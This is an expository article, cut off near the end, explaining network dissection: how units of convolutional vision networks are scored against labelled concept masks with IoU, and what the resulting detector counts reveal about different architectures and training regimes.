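# Network dissection: matching units in vision networks to human concepts

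## Units, activation maps and labelled images

Network dissection is a method for finding out what the parts of an image network respond to. For each part, it records where in a large set of pictures the part is active and compares those places with the regions that people have marked as tree, wheel, red and so on. The best-matching concept becomes the part's label. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, then the standard tool of computer vision. Researchers still disagree about how much they can learn about a network from these labels.

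### What a unit is

An image network is a stack of layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the output of the one before it, and the last outputs a score for each possible category, such as "kitchen" or "tiger shark". Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern these computations, until the scores fit the labels of the training images.

The weights in a convolutional layer are arranged in small grids called filters. The layer slides a filter across its input, and at each position it multiplies each weight by the input number underneath and adds up the products. Suppose every row of a 3-by-3 input is 0, 0, 1 (dark, dark, bright) and both rows of a 2-by-2 filter are −1, 1. The filter fits in four positions, and the sum is 0 at the two on the left and 2 at the two on the right. The output is a 2-by-2 grid with rows 0, 2, and its high values are where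 dark meets bright. If the filter moves one step at a time and stays inside the input, an H-by-W input and an m-by-n filter give an output of (H − m + 1) by (W − n + 1).

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) distinguishes convolutional layers by two properties: each output value depends only on a local patch of the input, and the same filter applies at every location. Dissection relies on both properties, and because the filter is the same across the whole image, the output grid maps where the filter's pattern occurs.

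Here, a unit is one such filter together with its output, also called a channel or a neuron. Its activation map is the grid of values it produces for one image, usually after the layer has replaced negative values with zero. A unit in a deep layer takes the maps of the layer below as input rather than raw pixels, so it can respond to arrangements of edges and, in still deeper layers, to arrangements of those arrangements. Some papers count every grid position as a separate unit. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a layer of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values as having 256 "functionally unique" units, and this report counts units in that sense.

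### Why deep layers have coarse maps

AlexNet, published by Krizhevsky and colleagues in 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three layers with no spatial grid. Its first layer moves filters 11 pixels wide across the image four pixels at a time, so an image 227 pixels wide yields (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across. Max pooling follows three of the convolutional layers. It keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and roughly halves the width of the map. After the third pooling step, the map is 6 by 6, and neighbouring positions correspond to points 32 pixels apart in the image.

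Each of those positions draws on a large area. The receptive field of a unit at a given position is the region of the input image that can affect its value there. By the final pooling step in AlexNet this region is 195 pixels wide, most of the picture. Much of it has little effect in practice, though. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the area that counts. They took the images that excited a unit most, covered each with a small random patch at about 5,000 different places in turn, and recorded how far the activation moved. Their figures for an AlexNet-style network trained on scenes show the two widths drifting apart with depth:

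| Layer | Units | Map size | Receptive field in theory (pixels wide) | Receptive field as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

"Conv" marks the output of a convolutional layer, and "pool" marks the output of the pooling step after it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a pixel's influence on a unit falls off roughly along a bell curve from the centre of the unit's receptive field, so the effective area is a fraction of the theoretical one.

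The layers with the most interesting units have the blurriest maps. A 6-by-6 grid can show that a tree is in the left half of a photograph, but it is too coarse to trace the branches.

### Concept masks and overlap

Network dissection compares a unit's activation map with concept masks. A concept mask is the set of pixels in an image that a person has marked as showing a given concept. Masks can overlap, since a pixel on the leg of a black cat belongs to the masks for "cat", "leg" and "black". In some later work, the masks come from a segmentation model, a second network trained to outline things.

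To compare a unit with a mask, Bau and colleagues stretch the unit's activation map to the size of the mask and call the unit active at each pixel where the map's value exceeds a threshold. The standard measure of how well the active pixels match the mask is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one.

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

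Here M is the set of pixels where the unit is active, and L is the concept mask. Suppose an image is 4 pixels by 4. Below, T marks a pixel that shows part of a tree where the unit is inactive, U marks a pixel where the unit is active but there is no tree, B marks a pixel with both, and a dot marks a pixel with neither.

```
.  T  T  .
.  B  B  U
.  B  T  U
.  .  .  .
```

The tree covers six pixels, the unit is active on five, and they share three. The union has 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 pixels, so the IoU is 3/8, or 0.375. IoU ranges from 0, when no pixels are shared, to 1, when the match is perfect.

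IoU falls when a unit misses pixels of the concept and when it is active outside the concept. A unit active on only one of the six tree pixels would score 1/6. A unit active on all sixteen pixels would score 6/16, or 0.375, the same score as the unit in the drawing, which at least roughly follows the tree. An IoU value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the images the concept fills and how often the unit is active. Network dissection adds up the intersection and union pixels over a whole collection of labelled images before dividing, and it fixes how often each unit counts as active, which rules out a unit that is active everywhere.

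IoU scores on real images are far lower than 0.375, but a unit with a low score can still be useful. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in a scene classifier that matches airplanes with an IoU of just 0.09. They then tested whether the unit's highest value anywhere in a picture passed a cut-off. With this test, they could distinguish airplanes from other objects in photographs from a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

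### Looking at the strongest patches

Before 2017, researchers mostly studied units by eye. First-layer filters are easy to inspect because their weights can be displayed as small pictures of edges and colours. For deeper layers, researchers usually looked at the image patches that activated a unit most strongly.

Girshick and colleagues ran about 10 million image regions through their network, sorted them by the activation of a single unit, and displayed the regions that activated it most. Some units responded to people or text, and one responded to red blobs. Another responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, an early example of a lasting problem in labelling units, since "dog face" can describe a unit well even when another label does too. The researchers interpreted the layer as combining a few class-specific units with a distributed representation of shape, texture and colour.

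Viewers can also misinterpret patches. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) displayed the nine strongest patches for each unit, and in one case the nine seemed to have nothing in common. By tracing activations back through the layers to the pixels that produced them, they found that this unit was responding to the grass in the background, whereas people look first at the objects in the foreground. A more basic worry came from an earlier study, quoted by Bau and colleagues, which found random mixtures of units just as meaningful as single units.

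### Object detectors in a scene classifier

Zhou and colleagues made patch-viewing closer to a measurement. They compared two networks of identical design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object categories. The other had learned, without any object labels, to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery.

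"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" gives a hint that objects matter to a network trained only to classify scenes. The experiment started with a correctly classified picture and repeatedly deleted the segment whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the picture. The remaining segments included the bed in 87% of bedrooms, a bookcase in 96% of bookstores and paintings in 81% of art galleries.

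Workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the units. Each worker saw the 60 images that most strongly activated one unit, cropped to the active region. The worker named the common theme in free text, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six levels, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Three planted images that plainly did not belong tested whether the worker was paying attention. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

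Units in the early layers of both networks mostly responded to colours and simple elements. In the last convolutional layer, the scene network had more object units than the object network. Of the scene network's 256 units in that layer, fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people, and six to lamps, each to a different kind. The object network's units were less surprising because they tended to follow its training categories, and fifteen of them responded to dogs.

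The number of units that detected an object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often the object appears in scene photographs, but much more strongly (0.84) with how much it helps to tell one scene from another. So the scene labels indirectly carried information about objects, and the network learned to detect those that helped it classify scenes. However, 115 of the 256 units detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that some of these responded to textures or parts.

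The procedure was hard to repeat because it took so much labour. AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold 1,376 units, so at 60 images per unit, evaluating one network at one moment in its training meant inspecting more than 80,000 images. Workers also chose their own words, which someone had to translate by hand into the categories of an annotated dataset before comparing them with real objects. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) say they automated the job because human evaluation does not scale to much larger networks such as ResNet. Once the masks are drawn, a computer can score any number of networks against the same concepts.

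### Four meanings of "this unit detects trees"

Whoever does the labelling, the resulting sentence is ambiguous. "This unit detects trees" can mean any of the following:

1. The unit is active on trees. Some trees, at least, excite it strongly.
2. The unit is active only on trees. Where it is active, there is a tree.
3. The unit is active on all trees. Where there is a tree, it is active.
4. The network uses the unit for trees. Disturb the unit, and what the network does with trees changes.

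The strongest patches are good evidence for claim 1. They provide evidence about claim 2 only at the very top of the unit's range, and no evidence about claim 3, because a tree that doesn't activate the unit never appears in the top 60.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an AlexNet unit that shows how wide that gap can be. The unit is in a layer without a spatial grid, so it has a single value per image. Of the 60 ImageNet photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so it easily qualifies as a butterfly detector under the 75% rule of Zhou and colleagues. But the test set held 1,241 Monarch photographs, so those 59 are only about 5% of them, and 72 others produced no activation. A lower threshold includes more Monarchs, but then claim 2 fails. At the threshold that best balanced hits against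 false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. That figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 was a Monarch, and even a fairly selective unit would respond to many more images of other things. Still, "butterfly detector" overstates what the unit does, since it misses about 95% of Monarchs when the threshold is high.

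Claims 2 and 3 also support conflicting choices of label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows this with an invented unit that is active on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label tried | Share of active pictures that fit the label (claim 2) | Share of fitting pictures where the unit is active (claim 3) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
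| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By claim 2 alone, "animal" and any broader label are as good as "pet", while "dog" and "cat" are both perfect labels by claim 3 alone. "Pet" is the single best label only when judged by IoU. However, a middling IoU does not show which of the two claims has failed. The papers also use conflicting names for these shares. Gale and colleagues call the claim 2 share "precision", while Oikarinen and colleagues call it "recall" and use "precision" for the claim 3 share.

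Claim 4 is a different sort of claim because it concerns the unit's effect on the network's output. A unit could be active on every tree and nothing else while the layers above it gave its output no weight. It could also matter greatly for some other purpose, such as telling ski resorts from beaches. Bau and colleagues (2020) ask whether a unit that activates on trees is a spurious correlation or has a causal role. Comparing masks with activation maps cannot settle this, however well they match, because the comparison leaves the network unchanged. Testing claim 4 requires forcing the unit to zero, or switching it on where it was off, and seeing how the output changes.

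## How network dissection scores and labels a unit

Network dissection can only give a unit a label that already exists in its probe dataset. Bau and colleagues therefore started by merging five existing datasets into one that covered everything from single colours to whole scenes. They named it Broden, for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". It has 63,305 images, according to their slides for the paper.

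### What Broden contains

ADE, a collection of annotated scene photographs, supplied labels for scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context added more object labels, and Pascal-Part added more part labels. Material labels came from OpenSurfaces and texture labels from the Describable Textures Dataset. A program assigned the colour labels.

| Category | Average images per concept | Number of concepts | Where the labels come from |
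|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 59,250 | 11 | a program |
| Materials | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Parts | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Objects | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Textures | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scenes | 38 | 468 | ADE |

The number of images per label varies widely. The average scene label applies to only 38 images, while the average colour appears in about 94% of the collection.

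Most of the labels mark individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image. The concept mask for the texture "chequered" therefore covers the whole picture, and a unit that is active on only half of it counts as missing the other half, even if the pattern doesn't reach that far. For colours, the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with the method looks up each pixel's red, green and blue values in a table that gives the most probable of eleven names: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. Earlier researchers had derived the table from pictures on Google Images.

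The five sources sometimes use different names for the same thing, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym until each label corresponded to an English word. They excluded 29 synonyms as too general, including "machine" for "car", which could have merged cars with other machines. They also ignored words for position, so a pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part has only the labels "cat" and "leg" in Broden, besides its colour. They kept only labels with at least ten images.

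The six counts in the table add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197 concepts. The difference probably comes from labels that belong to more than one category, such as a word that names an object in one source and a part in another. The code assigns each of these labels to the category in which it has the most coverage.

### From activation map to score

The method treats each unit's activations as an outline of a concept and scores that outline against every concept in Broden. The network needs no further training and processes the images only once, while the code stores each unit's activation maps.

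Each unit then gets its own threshold, T, the value its activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a map has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so a unit produces about 10.7 million values across Broden. About 53,000 of them exceed T, which is fewer than one per image on average. Because every unit has its own threshold, a unit whose values reach the hundreds is active about as often as one whose values rarely pass 5.

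The maps are much coarser than the concept masks, so the next step stretches them by bilinear interpolation. This places each value at the centre of the receptive field that produced it and fills the pixels in between with weighted averages of the surrounding values. Halfway between neighbouring values of 2 and 10, for example, the stretched map has the value 6. If T is 8, only the quarter of the gap nearest the 10 counts as active. The outline of an active region therefore depends partly on the interpolation. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code from the same MIT group, gives slightly different results because it stretches the maps with a different function.

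For unit k and image x, let M_k(x) be the set of pixels where the stretched map reaches T, and let L_c(x) be the mask for concept c. The unit's score for the concept is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images that have at least one label in the same category as c, because Broden's sources labelled different things. A photograph from OpenSurfaces, for example, has labels for materials but not for objects. If a unit were active on a chair in that photograph, the activity would count as a mistake in the unit's score for "chair", so the code leaves the photograph out of that score.

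Gaps in an image's labels still affect the score, however. If an annotator outlined three cars in a street and skipped a fourth, activity on the fourth lowers the unit's score for "car". Unlabelled pixels can be ignored instead, but according to a comment in the code from Bau and colleagues, this doesn't work that well. Large regions also count more than small ones because the method adds up pixels before dividing, so one bus that fills a photograph can outweigh dozens of distant buses.

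The whole procedure is short:

```
for each unit k:
    run every image x through the network and store the map A_k(x)
    T_k = the value that 0.5% of all stored entries exceed

for each unit k and each image x:
    S = A_k(x), stretched bilinearly to the size of the masks
    M = the pixels where S >= T_k
    for each concept c whose category has a label in x:
        shared[k,c] += number of pixels in both M and L_c(x)
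        either[k,c] += number of pixels in M or L_c(x) or both

for each unit k:
    IoU[k,c] = shared[k,c] / either[k,c]   for every concept c
    label[k] = the concept with the highest IoU
    k is a detector if that IoU > 0.04

unique detectors = number of different labels among the detectors
```

An image can count towards a concept's score even if it doesn't show the concept. If a street photograph has object labels but no boat, L_c(x) is empty for "boat", and all the unit's active pixels in the photograph go into the union for "boat", which penalises false alarms.

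Scoring the last convolutional layer of AlexNet takes about 40 minutes with the original code.

### One unit worked through

Suppose a unit is active on 400,000 pixels of a probe dataset. Of these, 300,000 are in images with object labels and 200,000 are in images with part labels (some images have both). All 400,000 are in images with colour labels, because every image has them. The table shows three candidate labels, with invented pixel counts in thousands.

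| Candidate | Category | Active pixels that count | Concept pixels | Shared pixels | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | object | 300 | 250 | 50 | 500 | 0.100 |
| wheel | part | 200 | 40 | 16 | 224 | 0.071 |
| black | colour | 400 | 5,000 | 200 | 5,200 | 0.038 |

"Car" has the highest score, and 0.100 is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit becomes a car detector.

"Black" falls below the cut-off even though half of the unit's active pixels are black, because black is common in photographs and the unit is inactive on 96% of black pixels. "Wheel" passes only because its score is restricted to images with part labels. If all 400,000 active pixels counted, the union for "wheel" would be 424,000 pixels and the score would be 0.038.

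Bau and colleagues keep only the top label, so the result omits "wheel", which may be what the unit responds to. The unit is active on 40% of all wheel pixels but only 20% of all car pixels, and its blurry activation map may spill over from the wheels onto the rest of the car. Real units can also respond to more things than one label covers. Among the GoogLeNet units that Bau and colleagues show, one is active on both horses and dogs, and another on both jets and white ellipsoids.

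The code's output file lists the best label in each category with its score, so it includes some runners-up. Our unit would be listed with "car", "wheel" and "black". If "truck" had scored 0.09, the file would still omit it, because "car" has a higher score in the object category.

The threshold removes information earlier in the process. Suppose T is 8 and the unit reaches 7 on every bicycle in the dataset. Those activations don't affect the score, although the layers above still receive them and may use them. Whether the unit reaches 9 or 90 on cars also makes no difference to the score.

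### Detectors and unique detectors

Real scores are mostly of the same order of magnitude as the invented ones. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show selected units from three networks. These units match houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoU scores from 0.058 to 0.293. They report that moving the cut-off from 0.04 changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

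Several units in a layer often match the same concept, so the number of unique detectors, which counts each concept once, can be much lower than the total number of detectors. In the slides from Bau and colleagues, an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene has 81 object detectors among the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, but only 40 unique ones. Units 144 and 200, for example, both match "mountain", with scores of 0.13 and 0.11. Zhou and colleagues measure a network's interpretability by its number of unique detectors because this better reflects the diversity of the concepts.

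According to the papers, each unit counts only under its top label, but a sample script in the released code handles the six categories separately and counts a unit in every category where its best label passes the cut-off. The invented unit above would count as both an object detector (for "car") and a part detector (for "wheel"). If Bau and colleagues used this script for their published figures, some of the 81 object detectors may have a texture or a scene as their top label, and the total over all categories may count some units twice.

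### Masks from a segmentation model

In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's masks with the output of Unified Perceptual Parsing, a segmentation model that other researchers had trained on the ADE photographs. They added colour names as before and dissected VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The test images came from the same collection as the network's training photographs but were not used in training.

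They also raised the share of positions at which a unit counts as active from 0.5% to 1%, and they wrote the score in terms of probabilities:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P(s_c \text{ and } a_u > t_u)}{P(s_c \text{ or } a_u > t_u)}$$

Here s_c means that the segmentation model marks a randomly chosen pixel as concept c, and a_u > t_u means that unit u is active there. The ratio is the same as before, because dividing both sums by the total number of pixels doesn't change it. Since the segmentation model can label any concept in any image, the score is no longer restricted to images with labels in the right category. The cut-off is still 0.04. Among the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the method found detectors for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

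The vocabulary has 1,825 concepts, most of them halves of objects. The segmentation model finds an unbroken region of pixels for an object such as an airplane, and a program draws a box around it and adds the top, bottom, left and right halves as extra parts. A unit that responds to the upper edge of something can then get a fitting label even if no annotator named that part. Bau and colleagues list 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, which add up to 1,823 rather than 1,825. Four halves for each object would make up 1,340 of the parts.

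The main advantage of a segmentation model is that it lets researchers test a unit on any image, whereas Broden limits them to photographs that annotators have already labelled. They can use the photographs that a network was built to classify, or new pictures from an image generator, which have no human masks. Bau and colleagues used the same model to dissect such a generator.

The masks are now predictions, so they contain errors. Bau and colleagues give the segmentation model's mean IoU as 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. IoU is the same whichever mask comes first, so a unit that traced a concept perfectly would score exactly as well against the model's masks as the model does against the true ones. For example, if an airplane covers 100 pixels and the model marks 60 of them plus 40 pixels of runway, the model's IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. A unit active on exactly the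 100 true pixels also gets 0.43. If the model did as well on the test images as its reported average, perfect object units would score only about 0.23 on average. Rare objects may pull that average down, so a perfect unit for a common object could score higher. Still, the airplane unit's score of 0.09 in the previous section is less low relative to 0.23 than to 1.

Errors can also raise a score. If the unit and the segmentation model both mistake the hull of a boat for an airplane, the method counts this as agreement. The unit's network and the segmentation model are both convolutional networks trained on photographs of scenes, so they may sometimes make the same mistakes. Human labels provide a check, and Bau and colleagues used them to test the airplane unit on ImageNet photographs, whose labels don't come from the segmentation model.

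### Concepts outside the vocabulary

Neither version can find a concept that its vocabulary lacks. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will get a low score, even if a person would recognise the concept at once. A low score can therefore mean that the unit responds to nothing a person could name, or that the vocabulary lacks the right name. The unit may also get the nearest available label. If Broden had no igloos, an igloo unit might be labelled a snow detector, since an overlap just above 0.04 is enough. A different dataset can therefore give the same unit a different label.

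In 2017, Bau and colleagues planned to add more concepts to later versions of Broden. The 2020 vocabulary lists more concepts than Broden, but it has fewer than 500 when halves of objects are not counted. It has no textures or scenes, so a unit that matched "chequered" in Broden would have to be labelled as an object, part, material or colour, or go without a label.

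## Comparing networks by the number of labelled units

Labelling units automatically let researchers compare whole networks. In 2017, Bau and colleagues dissected AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, each trained on either objects from ImageNet or scenes from Places, along with a set of AlexNets trained without human labels. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161. Most of their comparisons use the last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common, and rank the networks by number of unique detectors.

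### From colours to objects

Colours and textures dominate the labels in AlexNet's first two layers, and more objects and parts appear in the fifth. Human descriptions of the units follow the same pattern. The table counts the units in a scene-trained AlexNet for which raters accepted a human-written description.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
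| Units with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures make up 96% of the described units in conv1 but only 18% in conv5. The change is gradual, and objects already make up 44% of those in conv3. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

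In their 2020 dissection of a VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found units for 51 objects and 22 parts in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, they found units for 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of objects therefore peaks in the last layer and the number of parts slightly before it, though the difference in parts is small. These counts are not comparable with counts from Broden because they use a segmentation model's vocabulary and a looser activation threshold.

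The airplane unit described earlier, which has an IoU of 9.0% and a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet photographs, is unit 150 of conv5_3. The network was trained on labels for 365 scene categories, none of which named an airplane. Five of the categories concern aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs in them don't always show an airplane.

The two figures are compatible because the ImageNet test only checks whether the unit's highest value passes a cut-off, while IoU depends on the outline of the active region. But balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on airplanes and on other pictures, overstates how reliable the unit would be in use. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes. If both success rates were 85.6% and all categories were equally common, only about one in 85 pictures above the cut-off would show an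 airplane.

### Architecture and layer width

ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable. However, these networks also differ in width. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, and a layer can't have more unique detectors than units. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may favour large networks. When they divide the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG comes first.

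Dividing the number of distinct concepts a layer detects by its number of units favors smaller layers. Broden has 1,197 concepts, so a layer with 2,048 units can't score above about 58% even if it detects every one of them, while a layer with 512 units could score 100%.

Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on scenes. It had many more unique detectors than the standard AlexNet, although its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. The ratio of unique detectors to units must therefore have fallen to roughly 40% of its former value between 768 and 2,048 units, even though the layer detected at least about as many concepts as before. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it classify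 scenes. The comparison with the standard AlexNet doesn't isolate the effect of width, because they also replaced the fully connected layers after conv5 with a simple average of each activation map.

Networks of the same width can also differ in their number of unique detectors. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a training method that makes the filters in a layer less redundant. A ResNet-34 trained this way had more unique detectors at every layer than the ordinary version.

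A network can also rank first even if most of its units lack good labels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the 0.04 cut-off. It adds that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". A quarter of Broden's concepts is about 300, or 15% of the number of units in ResNet-152's last layer. Zhou and colleagues also found that object classes with more detectors in ResNet-152 don't have noticeably better ones. The correlation between the number of detectors and their average IoU was just 0.08.

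### Training images and training tasks

Networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. The likely reason, as in the hand-labelled networks of 2014, is that object detectors help to tell scenes apart. The counting method may also contribute. If the fifteen dog units in the 2014 ImageNet network all got the label "dog" from Broden, they would count as one unique detector.

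Zhou and colleagues also dissected twelve self-supervised networks, nearly all of them AlexNets. Self-supervised training replaces human labels with a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph, reassembling a shuffled picture or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. An AlexNet trained to classify Places scenes had more unique detectors than any of them.

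The task affected which concepts appeared. The colouring network, whose input has no colour, had almost no colour detectors. The sound and puzzle networks had some object and part detectors, perhaps because cars and people make characteristic sounds and because reassembling a picture requires matching the parts of things. Human labels other than categories can also produce many object detectors, as they did in a ResNet-18 that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch to help write captions.

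They concluded that self-supervision was much weaker than a large labelled dataset at producing interpretable units. That was a fair description of the tasks available in 2017, but not of a later method, MoCo v2, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. In *UniMoCo*, Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) dissected ResNet-50 networks trained with MoCo v2. Their own variant also treats photographs with the same label as matching, which let them vary the share of ImageNet labels from 0% to 100%.

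Even when trained without labels, the MoCo network had more detectors in total than a ResNet-50 trained conventionally on every label. The total rose further as the share of labels increased. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels. Dai and colleagues suspect that counting only a unit's top concept misses others it detects. On either measure, the lack of labels alone can't explain why the 2017 networks had so few object detectors.

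### Training conditions

To see how much depends on the details of training, Bau and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet on the same 205 scene categories.

| Version | Accuracy on scenes | Detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats from new random weights | about 50.0% each | similar numbers, both total and unique |
| No dropout | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | a marked drop |

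The agreement between the repeats suggests that the differences between networks in the other comparisons are not just due to chance differences in their starting weights, although this evidence comes from only three repeats of one small network.

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. This AlexNet used it only in the fully connected layers, which come after conv5. Applying it to conv5 itself seems to have a different effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that dropping whole channels of conv5 during training made its units match concepts less well, possibly because a network can't rely on a single unit that may be dropped and so spreads the information over several. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that dropout made the concepts of units clearer but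 more redundant. It measured clarity by the similarity of a unit's example images rather than by IoU, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread, which speeds up training. It gave the best accuracy in the table but the worst match with concepts, so accuracy is a poor guide to how many units will get labels. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to mix its units during training, like the random rotation that removed 80% of AlexNet's unique detectors in another of their experiments, but they didn't test this separately. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use batch normalisation and still have the most unique detectors, so the effect in AlexNet can't be assumed to hold for other architectures.

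Bau and colleagues also dissected the baseline network at different points in training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each, or 2.56 million images. This is slightly more than one pass through the training set and about 3% of the full run of 300,000 iterations. Units in conv5 did not generally begin as texture detectors and later become object detectors, though individual labels could change. In the longer study by Zhou and colleagues, one unit matched "road" before "car", and another matched "road" before "airplane".

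### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places and a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept in the first case and 135 in the second, just over half each time.

The units that changed usually came to match a concept that looked similar to the old one. Of the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. The other eight showed no clear pattern. A detector of white dogs matched "white" and "crystalline" before becoming a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors came to match horses and cows. In the opposite direction, several units became dog detectors.

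These figures describe top labels, so they may overstate how much the units themselves changed. If a unit scores 0.060 for "dog" and 0.058 for "horse", a slight shift in its activations can change its label.

### Detectors and transfer accuracy

Networks with more object detectors also tend to produce activations that are more useful for other tasks. To measure this, Bau and colleagues ran photographs of human actions through each network, took the activations from its last convolutional layer and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy correlated positively with the number of unique object detectors. Zhou and colleagues also found a positive correlation on two scene datasets and one object dataset.

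This correlation is weak evidence that having more detectors causes better transfer. The networks form two clusters, with the supervised ones high on both measures and the self-supervised ones low on both. Two such clusters produce a correlation even if the measures are unrelated within each cluster, and supervised training could raise each measure independently. The best network on the action photographs was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, although the same architecture trained on Places had more unique object detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that transfer also depends on whether the concepts suit the new task.

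Dai and colleagues provide a closer comparison because all their networks are ResNet-50s. They found that the total number of detectors followed transfer performance better than the number of unique detectors. The ordinary supervised network had the fewest detectors and scored an average precision of 53.5 out of 100 at locating objects in the Pascal VOC photographs, against 57.4 for the network trained without labels and 57.8 for the one trained with all the labels. But on ImageNet classification, the ordinary supervised network beat the label-free one by 76.5% to 71.1%. It had an advantage on that test because it had already trained on those categories, but the result shows that more detectors don't mean better performance on every task.

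### Vision transformers and other recent networks

The units in the early layers of a convolutional network have small receptive fields, which helps explain why they match colours and textures rather than whole objects. In a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, each patch can draw on information from all the others from the first layer on, so object detectors could in principle appear that early.

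In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared four transformers with the same architecture: one trained on labelled images, one trained on captioned images (CLIP), and two trained by self-supervision (DINOv2 and MAE). They labelled units with the method from *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) rather than by comparing masks. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and used CLIP to find the word that fit those images best, choosing from the 20,000 most common English words.

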